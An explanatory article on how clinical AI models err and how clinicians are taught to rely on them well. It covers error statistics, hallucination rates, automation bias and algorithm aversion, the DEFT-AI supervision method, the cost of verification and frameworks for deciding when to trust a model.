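# Teaching clinicians to treat AI outputs as fallible

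## How clinical models err, and what it means to rely on one well

A clinical model is software that turns patient data into a prediction, a diagnosis or a recommendation. Some clinical models mark a suspicious shadow on a chest X-ray or estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. Others produce text, such as draft replies to patients, summaries of records or lists of possible diagnoses. In most of these uses, a clinician reads the output and decides what to do with it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes this as a change of role from making decisions to reviewing a machine's proposals. This protects patients only if clinicians are good at reviewing, and AHRQ warns that they are not always.

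Reviewing well starts with knowing what mistakes to look for, and those depend on how the software arrives at its output.

### Classifiers

A classifier sorts cases into fixed categories, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia. Its developers start with a large set of correctly labeled examples. A training program runs each example through the model, compares the result with the label, and adjusts the model's numerical weights to bring the next result a little closer. After training, the model takes a new X-ray as a grid of pixel values and produces a score between 0 and 1. Someone must then choose a cutoff above which the score counts as positive. Lowering the cutoff catches more sick patients but causes more false alarms among healthy ones, and raising it does the reverse.

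A less obvious cause of error is that a model can learn to rely on the wrong feature. AHRQ compares this to a toddler with a shape-sorting toy whose blocks all differ in colour. The child may learn that red blocks go in the round hole, which works until someone brings a new set of blocks. In AHRQ's hypothetical but plausible medical example, most of the sepsis cases in the training records came from intensive care. A model may then learn to associate intensive care with sepsis and give too little weight to blood pressure or white cell count. It will then underestimate the risk of a patient on a general ward who has clear symptoms. A test on more records from the same hospital may not expose the shortcut, because the shortcut still works there.

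A model can also fail because of distribution shift, a difference between the patients or equipment it was trained on and those it is now used with. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a screening tool trained on data from a dengue outbreak. After the outbreak, the tool may go on diagnosing dengue in people who have influenza or a cold, even though nothing in the software has broken. A new scanner, or a move to a hospital with older patients, can have a similar effect. A disease with few training examples calls for extra care even without such a shift.

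### Counting the errors

Four measures describe how often a classifier goes wrong, and three of them come straight out of a table of counts. von Felten and colleagues use breast screening as their illustration: the test picks up 80% of cancers, correctly clears 90% of healthy women, and 1% of the women screened have cancer. For 1,000 women, a classifier with the same performance would produce these results:

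| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom it leaves unflagged, here 891 of 990. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flags that are correct, here 8 of 107, or about 7%. A clinician looking at a flag needs the positive predictive value, but von Felten and colleagues point out that physicians often give the sensitivity instead. The gap between 80% and 7% comes from the base rate, which is how common the disease is among the people tested.

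Plain accuracy is a poor substitute for any of these. The classifier in the table is 90% accurate because it is right about 899 women in 1,000, but a program that never flagged anybody would score 99% and find no cancers. Headline figures for medical AI call for the same caution. AHRQ cites a review of more than 500 radiology studies with a median diagnostic accuracy of 89.4%, and many of those studies had not tested their model on patients from elsewhere.

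*Model calibration* is how closely a model's stated probabilities match what happens. Of all the patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives an 80% chance of disease, about 80% turn out to have it. Suppose the classifier above printed "80% likely" beside each of its 107 flags. It would be badly calibrated, because only 8 of those women have cancer. "7% likely" would be about right. Good calibration doesn't make a model useful, though. A model that gave each of the 1,000 women a 1% risk would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide whom to examine.

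### Large language models

A large language model (LLM), the kind of software behind ChatGPT, produces free text instead of a category. Its developers train it to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, then train it further on examples of good answers. Given a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It produces drug doses the same way it produces any other text. Many products also search medical literature or the patient's record and add what they find to the question.

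AHRQ traces invented facts, usually called hallucinations, to this design, which selects likely words over verified ones. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for any misleading medical content that a model generates. In one of its examples, an LLM working from a published case record wrongly listed an irregular pulse among a patient's emergency department findings. A radiologist can check a false alarm on an X-ray by looking at the marked spot, but a reader has to go back to the record to find an error like this in a fluent summary. Kim and colleagues found that searching for sources and reasoning step by step both reduced hallucinations without eliminating them, though newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

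LLMs also learn unwanted patterns. AHRQ reports that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations when only the patient's race or sex differed. Error rates for medical text vary widely with the task and with what evaluators count as an error. Among the older evaluations AHRQ summarizes, one found errors in 70% of the notes written by software that listens to consultations, and another found hallucinations in 6% of drafted replies to patients.

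LLMs differ in how often they invent facts, which word prediction alone would not explain. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests factual recall in six subject areas, including health. It has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which is a model's wrong answers divided by all its responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% therefore means that in half of the cases where the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one when it could have admitted that it did not know, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

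In October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). It was 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

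A model that guesses more may still answer more questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, and its rate of 11% on the remaining 42% implies about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. For Claude Opus 5.5, the firm's net score of 48 (roughly, right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions) and its rate of 50% imply about 65 right and 17 wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, a definite answer from Opus would be wrong about one time in five, compared with one in fourteen for Carbon.

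These are trivia-like questions that don't involve patients, so the percentages are not rates of misdiagnosis. But they suggest that a bare warning that "LLMs hallucinate" is not very informative, since it covers rates of both 4% and 59%. The percentages also go out of date quickly. Carbon guessed more often than Argon, and GPT-6.2 Astra more often than GPT-6 Astra, so what a clinician has learned about one version may not hold after an update.

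### When clinician and model disagree

A clinician who knows how often a model errs still has to decide what to do when its output contradicts their own judgment. To study that decision, von Felten and colleagues use a scheme from earlier work by Max Schemmer and colleagues. A person records a first judgment, sees the model's output, and then gives a final answer. When either the first judgment or the model's output was right and the other was wrong, there are four possible outcomes.

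In an invented example, two radiologists, A and B, read the same 200 chest X-rays for pneumonia and make the same first judgments. Each is right on 160, and a classifier is right on 170. Each radiologist agrees with the classifier on 150 films, of which 140 are read correctly and 10 incorrectly. On the 50 films where they disagree, the classifier is right on 30 and the radiologist on 20.

| First judgment | Model | What the radiologist does | Outcome | A | B |
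|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct switch | 24 | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | Holds | Underreliance | 6 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | Holds | Correct refusal | 8 | 17 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Overreliance | 12 | 3 |

Two measures summarise the table:

- Relative AI reliance = correct switches ÷ all cases where switching was right
- Relative self-reliance = correct refusals ÷ all cases where refusing was right

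Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would both ideally equal 1. Radiologist A scores 24/30, or 0.80, on the first and 8/20, or 0.40, on the second. Radiologist B scores 0.50 and 0.85. Both finish with 172 correct readings out of 200, so a hospital that tracked only final accuracy could not tell that A follows the model too readily and B dismisses it too often. A lecture urging more scepticism might help A but would probably make B worse.

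Their joint result is also disappointing. The classifier alone reads 170 films correctly, so the radiologist's involvement adds two correct readings, when choosing the right reading in all 50 disagreements would add 20. Knowing where the model fails would help the radiologist get some of the other 18. Suppose that portable X-ray machines produced 15 of the 20 films that only the classifier misreads, but just 5 of the 30 that only the radiologist misreads. A radiologist who knew this could keep their own reading on portable films and defer to the classifier on the rest. That rule gets 40 of the 50 disagreements right, for a total of 180 correct readings.

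Calibrated reliance means trusting a model in proportion to how often it is right on the kind of case at hand. It describes the clinician's behaviour, whereas model calibration describes the software's probabilities. A clinician can ignore a well calibrated model, or rely sensibly on a badly calibrated one after learning how it tends to err.

The two measures exclude the 150 films on which the clinician's first judgment and the model agreed, because no one can tell whether the clinician relied on the model in those cases. These include 10 films that both got wrong, for which the patient gets a wrong diagnosis that looks doubly confirmed. The measures also require a first judgment made without the model, so they can't be used if the model's output is already on the screen when the clinician opens the film.

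### Automation bias and its neighbours

Radiologist A's twelve wrong switches might come from *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it against other evidence. The term comes from aviation research. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots used automated aids in simulated cockpits and described two kinds of error. Pilots overlooked a problem because the aid gave no warning, or they acted on a wrong instruction although other instruments contradicted it. Medical researchers later applied the idea to software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms and software that advises on prescriptions. A radiologist might miss a tumour that the software left unmarked, or a doctor might order a drug the software recommended although the patient's chart gives good reason to avoid it.

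Automation bias lies in skipping the check on a model's output. The final answer alone doesn't reveal whether that happened, so a count of switches to a wrong answer does not prove bias. A clinician might have looked at each film again, weighed the model's good record, and reasonably but wrongly changed their answer. AHRQ says time pressure and a heavy workload make the bias more likely, and notes the irony that hospitals often buy these tools to relieve those conditions.

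*Automation complacency* is poor monitoring of a system over time. It grows with the system's reliability, because after hundreds of correct outputs people watch less closely and the rare error gets through. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, whether or not a machine is involved. A clinician who suspects pneumonia, for example, may hardly examine an output that also points to pneumonia. The reliance measures do not capture that lapse because it happens when clinician and model agree. Finding out how often clinicians miss a model's errors requires experiments.

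### The "fallible partner"

Calling a model a "fallible partner" implies two things. The first is that people can measure its error rate for a particular version and kind of patient, which is much more useful than a disclaimer that the software can make mistakes. The second is that the model may make errors on different cases than the clinician does.

The radiology example depends on the classifier and the radiologist erring on different films. If the classifier erred only on films that the radiologist also misread, rejecting its advice would never be right. If the radiologist erred only where the classifier did, there would never be a reason to switch to the classifier's answer. The overlap between their errors has to be measured. A classifier trained on radiologists' labels may well have learned some of their mistakes.

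The word "partner" can mislead because a colleague can usually explain a judgment and tends to sound unsure when they are. A classifier often gives no reason for its score, and AHRQ notes that an LLM's false statements often sound confident and convincing. The clinician has to look beyond the wording for grounds for doubt, for instance in the patient's chart or the model's record on similar patients.

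## The view that clinicians should check every output

AI can be wrong without warning, so the simplest response is to check everything it produces before acting on it. The University of British Columbia's Faculty of Medicine (2026) tells its students to "Verify, then trust." People who hold this view are often keen users of AI. Raja-Elie Abdulnour, an intensive care physician in Boston and one of its main advocates, told the radio station WBUR in *What the next generation of doctors needs to know about AI* that these tools change his decisions every day, though he still regards every one of those decisions as his own.

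### Why check everything

The argument begins with clinicians' responsibility for their decisions. In an interview with ReachMD, a medical broadcaster, Abdulnour said he takes full responsibility for his decisions, whether the advice came from an AI, a resident or a consultant. A senior doctor who signs a resident's treatment plan without reading it has failed at the job, even if the plan turns out to be fine. On this view, a clinician who acts on an AI answer without examining it has failed in the same way.

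Checking only the answers that look wrong would not be enough, because an answer's wording reveals so little about whether it is right. Doctors often look harder at a case when something feels off. Hunton, The and Ilgen (2026), in *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI*, argue that a confident answer can dull this reaction. The doctor feels that the question is settled although nothing about the patient has become clearer. A chatbot also rarely challenges the user as a colleague might. Abdulnour calls this the "fluency trap".

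The clinician also has information that the model lacks. Many doctors now use software that drafts the note from the audio of a consultation. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) cites research in which omissions were the most common error in such notes. Rereading the note won't reveal an omission, because the text still makes sense without the missing sentence. If the note leaves out a patient's chest pain, only someone who heard the patient mention it will notice.

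### What the medical boards expect

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the boards that license and discipline US physicians. In April 2024 its delegates adopted a policy, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. The policy is nonbinding, as the legal news site JD Supra notes, but the boards can take away a physician's license. Because the boards have power only over the doctors who use AI software and not over the software itself, FSMB holds the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and accountable for any resulting harm.

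Under the policy, a physician who follows an AI recommendation should be able to give a reason for doing so, even if the outcome is good. A physician who departs from the recommendation should document why, and the reason should generally be that following it would have fallen below the standard of care. Physicians also may not ignore a result once the tool has produced it. Read literally, this rule covers even an idle question typed into a chatbot, so consulting a model creates work whether or not the physician follows its recommendation.

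FSMB does not want boards to ban AI models just because nobody can trace how they reach their outputs. But it says physicians should still offer a "reasonable interpretation" of how the model reached its output and explain why following or ignoring it meets the standard of care. FSMB also warns that physicians will probably be held responsible for errors in notes that AI drafts for them. Inadequate records were the basis for 6% of the boards' disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019.

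The policy was still in place in May 2026, when FSMB announced a review in *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*. The workgroup will reassess the 2024 guidance and draft recommendations or model guidelines, focusing particularly on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision. Such tools are a problem for the 2024 policy, which assumes that a physician sees the output before it affects the patient. FSMB gave no date for the workgroup's results.

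### DEFT-AI, a method for supervisors

Requiring doctors to justify their use of AI doesn't teach them how to do it. The best-known teaching method is DEFT-AI, a structured conversation between a supervisor and a trainee who has just used AI. It adapts an older teaching framework called DEFT (diagnosis, evidence, feedback and teaching). Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) present the method in a New England Journal of Medicine review, *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*. They worry that trainees who hand their reasoning to a model will lose skills, never acquire them, or learn the model's mistakes as facts.

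Hunton and colleagues describe the kind of case in which a supervisor might use it. An emergency medicine resident sees a young patient with several weeks of recurrent fevers, a rash, and pains that move from joint to joint. The resident has never met anything like it and asks a chatbot for possible diagnoses. Following the account in *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, a summary on the site HealthManagement.org, the conversation would run roughly like this:

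1. Diagnosis. The supervisor asks how the resident made sense of the symptoms and arrived at a list of diagnoses. Then come questions about the AI: which tool, what the resident typed, and whether any follow-up questions tested the answer. The supervisor wants to know whether the chatbot's list added to the resident's own thinking or replaced it.
2. Evidence. The resident gives the findings for and against the leading diagnosis, and says what evidence there is that this tool is any good at such questions. The supervisor may ask for the case again without AI, which soon shows how much of the reasoning was the resident's.
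3. Feedback. The resident goes first, naming what they missed about the patient and what they might have done better with the tool. The supervisor's comments build on that.
4. Teaching. The supervisor fills the gaps, which may concern the causes of recurrent fever, the wording of prompts, or how to compare an answer with a guideline.
5. AI recommendation. They settle how the resident should use AI from now on. Chang and Day (2025), in *Foundations of AI in Clinical Education*, suggest asking whether the resident should keep using it for cases like this, and under how much supervision.

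The last step often depends on which of two working styles the clinician uses. A "centaur" divides the work and keeps the critical judgments, while a "cyborg" goes back and forth with the AI throughout a task. Abdulnour and colleagues recommend the centaur style when the risk or uncertainty is high and the cyborg style for well-defined, low-risk tasks. The University of British Columbia is stricter with its students, limiting cyborg work to tasks like emails and study plans and forbidding them to use AI on real patient cases.

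Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a set of slides for hospital doctors who teach, reduces the method to three points for busy wards: what the trainee asked, how they verified the answer and how it changed their thinking. It also recommends that trainees commit to their own view before consulting the AI.

DEFT-AI works best when the supervisor knows the right answer. Hunton and colleagues note that supervisors may be less sure of themselves in complex or unfamiliar cases, which are the cases where trainees are most likely to ask for help. Some trainees will also know the software better than their teachers.

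### What medical schools teach

Stanford made AI teaching compulsory for all its medical and physician assistant students from fall 2025. Stanford Medicine's *Paging Dr. Algorithm* lists four objectives: how the different types of AI work, how to use them in practice, the ethical and legal issues, and how to evaluate the information they provide. Students learn to judge AI with the statistics they already use for diagnostic tests, such as sensitivity and specificity. This fits slightly awkwardly with the view that clinicians should check every output, because doctors don't repeat every blood test but learn how often the test is wrong and allow for it. Stanford is closer to that view on students' own work. Under its *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025), students are responsible for any AI content they submit and are expected to verify it.

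Other US schools will soon have to teach something similar. The Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME) accredits programs that grant the MD degree. Its standards for 2027–28, in *Functions and Structure of a Medical School* (2026), require teaching on the "appropriate use of artificial intelligence" in diagnosis and patient management. LCME lets each school decide what counts as appropriate. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) may provide more detail. According to *Artificial Intelligence Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*, it is writing national competencies and planned to publish them in fall 2026. The American Medical Association has also committed to producing model learning objectives.

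Estimates of how much medical schools already teach about AI vary widely. AAMC reports that 77% of US and Canadian schools included AI in their curricula in 2024, up from 53% a year earlier. In May 2026, Raka and colleagues searched the public materials of the 25 US medical schools with the most federal research funding and found that only two had formally built AI into the core curriculum. The AAMC figure may include schools that offer only a single lecture, and the search may have missed teaching that schools don't mention publicly. A 2026 student survey cited in the Ochsner slides is perhaps a better guide. In it, 88.7% of US medical students used ChatGPT, and 31.6% reported any formal AI teaching. None of these figures measure whether teaching makes people better at catching errors.

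### Three checks on one answer

*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), a physician's essay, distinguishes three kinds of verification. Source verification means checking whether the references exist and contain the information claimed. Interpretation verification means checking whether the model interpreted them correctly, including their limitations. Summary verification means checking whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the individual patient.

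Abdulnour described a case to WBUR that shows how much they differ. His patient was on a ventilator with pneumonia, and a test came back positive for streptococcus. The team was ready to switch to an antibiotic aimed narrowly at that bacterium. But Abdulnour remembered that the patient had had the same symptoms and test result a few months earlier, and that treatment for streptococcus had not helped. He wondered whether the test was picking up the old infection. He asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool that searches medical literature, and it answered that the result could be a false positive and listed its sources.

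In this case, the doctor can check the sources quickly by opening each reference and looking for a statement that the test can stay positive after an infection has gone.

Interpretation verification means reading the studies properly, to check how long after an infection people still tested positive and whether those people were similar to a patient on a ventilator. A study that followed its patients for only six weeks would provide little evidence about an infection several months old, even if the model had quoted it word for word.

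Checking a summary depends on knowing the patient. Almost any patient's positive result could be false, but WBUR put the false positive rate at only 3% to 4%. This patient was different because of the earlier illness. A doctor who didn't know about it could have confirmed every reference and still had no good reason to hold back the narrow antibiotic. The doctor also has to weigh the risk that a narrow drug will miss the real infection against the risk that a broad one will expose the patient to more treatment than necessary.

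Abdulnour read every word, looked at the references and kept the antibiotics broad. The patient improved enough to come off the ventilator, and later testing showed that the answer had been right.

This example supports checking, though a single success proves little. Abdulnour already suspected a false positive when he asked about one, and he told ReachMD that these tools "will never fight our instinct". In a more demanding check, he would also have asked for the best evidence that the infection was current. *Beyond the Black Box* (Stephenson, Daum and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-minute workshop that teaches something similar to residents at the Mayo Clinic. Residents rephrase the question to see whether the answer changes and ask the model about its limitations and uncertainty, then compare its claims with outside sources.

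*Teaching Fellows About AI* (2026), a handout on DEFT-AI from the American Academy of Allergy, Asthma and Immunology, recommends asking the AI to explain its reasoning. Ashoo warns that the model generates this explanation too, and that it may not accurately describe how the model reached its conclusion. A physician answering to a medical board would have a much sounder defence in the studies and the patient's history than in a plausible story about the software.

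### The cost of checking

Ashoo objects that if a doctor has to read the studies, weigh the conflicting evidence and reach a conclusion independently, the model saves very little work, and it's hard to see why anyone would use it.

Suppose a doctor has 20 clinical questions a day, and researching each one unaided takes 12 minutes. With a model, reading the answer takes 1 minute, opening the references takes 2, and reading the studies and applying them to the patient takes 9. Using the model and fully checking its answer therefore also takes 12 minutes per question, or four hours a day, so the model saves no time.

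Checking an answer sometimes takes much less work than finding it. A model's output may include a diagnosis that the doctor had overlooked but can confirm with one test, and Ashoo accepts that AI can be useful in this way. For everything else, defenders of the view reply that the effort spent checking should depend on how serious a mistake would be. Stephenson and colleagues teach residents that a draft leaflet for patients may need only reading and editing, but that a suggested diagnosis or treatment should be treated as a hypothesis and verified before use. Abdulnour told ReachMD that his scepticism rises with the stakes and is very high when he is changing an antibiotic in intensive care. FSMB likewise wants boards to apply more scrutiny as a tool's work comes closer to practising medicine.

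In the invented example, suppose 4 of the 20 questions could lead to serious harm. The doctor checks those answers fully and, for the other 16, only opens the references. This cuts the daily checking time from 240 minutes to 96, but the doctor doesn't find out whether those 16 answers report the studies correctly. If one answer in 20 misreports a study, the doctor will miss about four such errors in a five-day week.

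That may well be a sensible trade, since most of the four would do little damage. But it means no longer fully checking every output, and it relies on doctors to recognise which outputs are dangerous, including ones that seem harmless, such as a leaflet that gives the wrong dose of a blood thinner.

A doctor also can't tell from the stakes how likely the model is to be wrong. A doctor with time for four full checks could choose them better by knowing which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, as well as which mistakes would do the most harm. Extra time may not help a doctor who lacks the knowledge to use it. Hunton and colleagues point out that clinicians tend to turn to AI for complex or ill-defined problems, which is when they should most doubt their own judgment. The resident with the feverish patient could spend an hour on the chatbot's list and still not know enough to see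 what was wrong with it.

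## The view that clinicians should learn when to trust the model

Supporters of a second view want clinicians to base their trust in a model on how often it is right compared with them on similar cases, instead of being equally sceptical of all its outputs. If the chatbot is right more often than the resident on cases like the feverish patient's, a resident who distrusts it on principle will sometimes reject a correct diagnosis, with no benefit to the patient.

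### What too much doubt costs

Some doctors discount advice simply because it comes from AI. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written cases of possible urinary tract infection, then new diagnostic evidence, presented to some as an AI prediction and to others as the result of a urine dipstick, a test they use routinely. The two were equally accurate, but physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI. About a third largely ignored it. The clinics of these physicians used less technology than the others, but their clinical practice and prescribing were similar.

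Clinicians can become less accurate by rejecting a model's advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), three professors and ten residents diagnosed 100 ear images, then repeated the task three months later with a classifier's answers in view. The classifier was right about the main diagnosis in 95 images. In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the classifier's. Clinicians were right 96% of the time when they then accepted its answer, but in only 33 of 104 cases when they rejected it.

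When they disagreed with the classifier, the professors accepted its answer 66% of the time and the senior residents 84%. With its help, the professors improved from 78.7% to 89.7% and the senior residents from 65.0% to 93.8%, which put the residents ahead. But the study included only three professors, too few to support a firm conclusion. The researchers also used only images on which two specialists had agreed, which may have excluded the difficult ones where a professor's doubts would be most useful.

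Endoscopists showed the same tendency with Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners disregarded correct advice and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. They used correct advice to fix an initial mistake in only about 8%.

Psychologists call this *algorithm aversion*. It appears in roughly 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts, according to a JAMA essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, summarised in *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026).

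Clinicians can trust AI too much or too little. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a sample of mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, whereas 223 dermatologists in an earlier experiment had relied little on AI. *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating decision support, criticises researchers for rarely analysing the two failures together. Researchers look for ways to increase trust when clinicians reject good advice, but look at the model's accuracy when clinicians accept bad advice.

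### Four zones

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) turned this view into a framework, published in the journal NEJM AI. They were responding to a trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which a chatbot's errors misled physicians who had taken a course on AI. The framework places a task on two dimensions. The first is relative accuracy, or whether the clinician or the model is right more often. The second is how far their errors differ. This gives four zones, which imply roughly the following workflows:

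- **Human-dominant.** The clinician is clearly more accurate, and the model seldom catches what the clinician misses. The clinician decides and can usually do without the model.
- **AI-dominant.** The model is clearly more accurate, and the clinician seldom catches its mistakes. Its answer stands unless the clinician knows something about the patient that the model doesn't.
- **Hybrid review.** One is more accurate, but the other catches enough of its mistakes to be worth consulting. The stronger one leads and the other reviews.
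- **Disagreement resolution.** The two are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. Each answers separately, and the clinician spends the available time on the cases where they differ, perhaps getting a third opinion or another test.

The right zone depends on the task and the clinician. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) reports that Emanuel and his co-authors expect AI working alone to outperform supervised AI at several kinds of medical reasoning, but they make an exception for radiology, where it has not reliably beaten physicians. In the ear study, when residents rejected the classifier's answer, senior residents were right in 14 of 30 cases and junior residents in 8 of 48.

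Physicians may already adjust their reliance in this way to some extent. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians wrote plans for primary care and specialist cases and then saw an AI's recommendations. They left their plans unchanged in 22.1% of primary care cases but only 7.5% of specialist ones. Their adherence to recommended practice on the specialist cases doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%. This is encouraging, but the scoring penalised omissions more than unnecessary tests, which favoured the long checklists that models tend to produce.

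UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* describes a 2025 study that combined physicians' diagnoses with those of five LLMs on more than 2,000 written cases. Groups of models beat 85% of the human diagnosticians, but humans often knew the answer when the models failed, as analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports. Groups containing several humans and several models did best. However, the researchers combined the answers by calculation, so no doctor had to decide which answer to believe.

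Clinicians can also unintentionally make the model's errors less independent of their own. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes an experiment in which some clinicians gave their opinion before the AI answered. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's answer then included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first, even though it had been instructed to reason independently. A doctor who types in a suspected diagnosis and asks for a second opinion may therefore get an answer that just repeats the first.

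Physicians do not always account for overlap between an AI prediction and other information. When Huang and colleagues showed physicians the AI prediction and a second signal that added no new information, the physicians treated the second signal as further evidence.

### When a reviewer improves on the model

Suppose a clinician and a model answer the same yes/no question about 1,000 patients, such as whether each has pneumonia. The clinician is right in 800 cases and the model in 900. If their errors are independent, the model is wrong in a tenth of the 200 cases that the clinician gets wrong, so both are wrong in 20. The clinician alone is wrong in the other 180, and the model alone is wrong in 80. Because the question has only two answers, they disagree in exactly those 260 cases.

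The second column below keeps both accuracies the same but lets the errors overlap more, so that both are wrong in 80 cases.

| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 780 |
| Only the clinician wrong | 180 | 120 |
| Only the model wrong | 80 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 80 |
| Disagreements | 260 | 140 |
| Correct if the model always prevails | 900 | 900 |
| Correct if a reviewer settles every disagreement correctly | 980 | 920 |
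| Share of disagreements a reviewer must settle correctly to beat the model | more than 69% | more than 86% |

A reviewer who always sides with the model gets 900 cases right. To do better when the errors are independent, the reviewer has to settle more than 180 of the 260 disagreements correctly, or 69%. Tossing a coin would settle about 130 correctly, for a total of about 850, which is better than the clinician alone but worse than the model. When the errors overlap more, the required share rises to 86% and the possible gain is smaller.

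The threshold is simply the share of disagreements in which the model is right. If the clinician makes C errors and the model makes M, and B of those are on the same cases, then:

threshold = (C − B) ÷ (C + M − 2B)

When the clinician and the model are equally accurate, the threshold is 50%, however much their errors overlap. When the model makes half as many errors as the clinician, as it does here, the threshold is at least 67%, and it reaches 100% if the clinician also errs on every case the model gets wrong.

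In the same example, scepticism can also lead to errors. A clinician who catches all 80 of the errors that only the model makes but accepts just half of its 180 corrections would get 890 cases right, ten fewer than the model alone.

The same calculation works on real decisions. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered multiple-choice dermatology questions, then saw an LLM's answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. In 219 decisions, only the physician or only the model was right. The model was right in 171 of them, so the threshold was 78%. The physicians accepted 110 of the 171 corrections and kept 31 of their own 48 correct answers, so they ended up right in 141 of the 219 decisions, or 64%.

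The model still raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the study's counts imply that the model alone scored about 87.5%. They lost 61 right answers by rejecting correct advice and 17 by following wrong advice. They and the model were both wrong in 44 decisions, compared with about 27 expected if their errors had been independent.

These sums give every mistake the same weight, but some medical mistakes are worse than others. A reviewer who gets 890 cases right might be preferable to a model that gets 900 right if the reviewer catches cancers the model misses and the model's extra correct answers only spare patients an unnecessary scan. A hospital that uses the calculation should therefore count dangerous errors separately.

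### Models that state their own uncertainty

Disagreements would be easier to settle if the model flagged its doubtful answers. MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI* describes a proposal by Leo Anthony Celi, a physician and MIT researcher, and his colleagues to design models that do this. The software first estimates its own certainty. If that estimate is higher than the evidence supports, the software can flag the mismatch or recommend a particular test, taking more of the patient's history, or consulting a specialist.

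Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond overconfidence*, explain the reasoning behind the design, which they call BODHI (Bridging, Open, Discerning, Humble, Inquiring). The model's behaviour depends on how complex the case is and how much harm a mistake could do. For a simple, low-risk case, it mostly just answers. It asks questions if the case is unusual, defers to a human if the case is dangerous, even if it looks simple, and escalates the decision if the case is both unusual and dangerous. In their fictional example, a model estimates a 72% chance, plus or minus 11 points, that a 78-year-old has fluid in the lungs, and warns the resident that it learned mostly from younger patients. The resident can see why that warning applies to this patient.

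The project's website, *BODHI Framework*, gives preliminary results for GPT-4.1 mini, a small, older OpenAI model, on difficult health questions. With instructions based on the framework, the model asked for more context in 97.3% of its answers, up from 7.8%, and overall quality rose by 16.6 percentage points. The team believes that a model should nearly always ask for context on questions like these. But if the model almost always asks, clinicians can't use its requests to identify the doubtful cases. A better test would include easy cases and check whether the model answered them without asking for more context.

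Someone also has to check whether the model's stated certainty matches how often it is right. Researchers have separately tested, in trials, whether clinicians use such signals well.

### Finding out who is more accurate

One objection is that clinicians seldom know how their own accuracy compares with the model's. In an older talk to medical students, reported in Health Exec's *AI experts to med students*, Herbert Chase of Columbia University described a hospital sepsis alert that "basically everybody ignores". Nobody had tested its sensitivity or specificity, so the staff could not know whether they were avoiding false alarms or missing sick patients. Doctors may not know their own error rates either, because they often don't hear what happened to the patients they sent home.

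Supporters reply that hospitals can measure what individual clinicians can't. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, recommends that hospitals monitor disagreements between clinicians and AI, periodically audit how clinicians perform without it, and document why clinicians accept or reject its advice. To fill in the first four rows of the table above, a hospital would ask clinicians to record their answer before seeing the model's, then compare both answers with the diagnosis that later tests establish.

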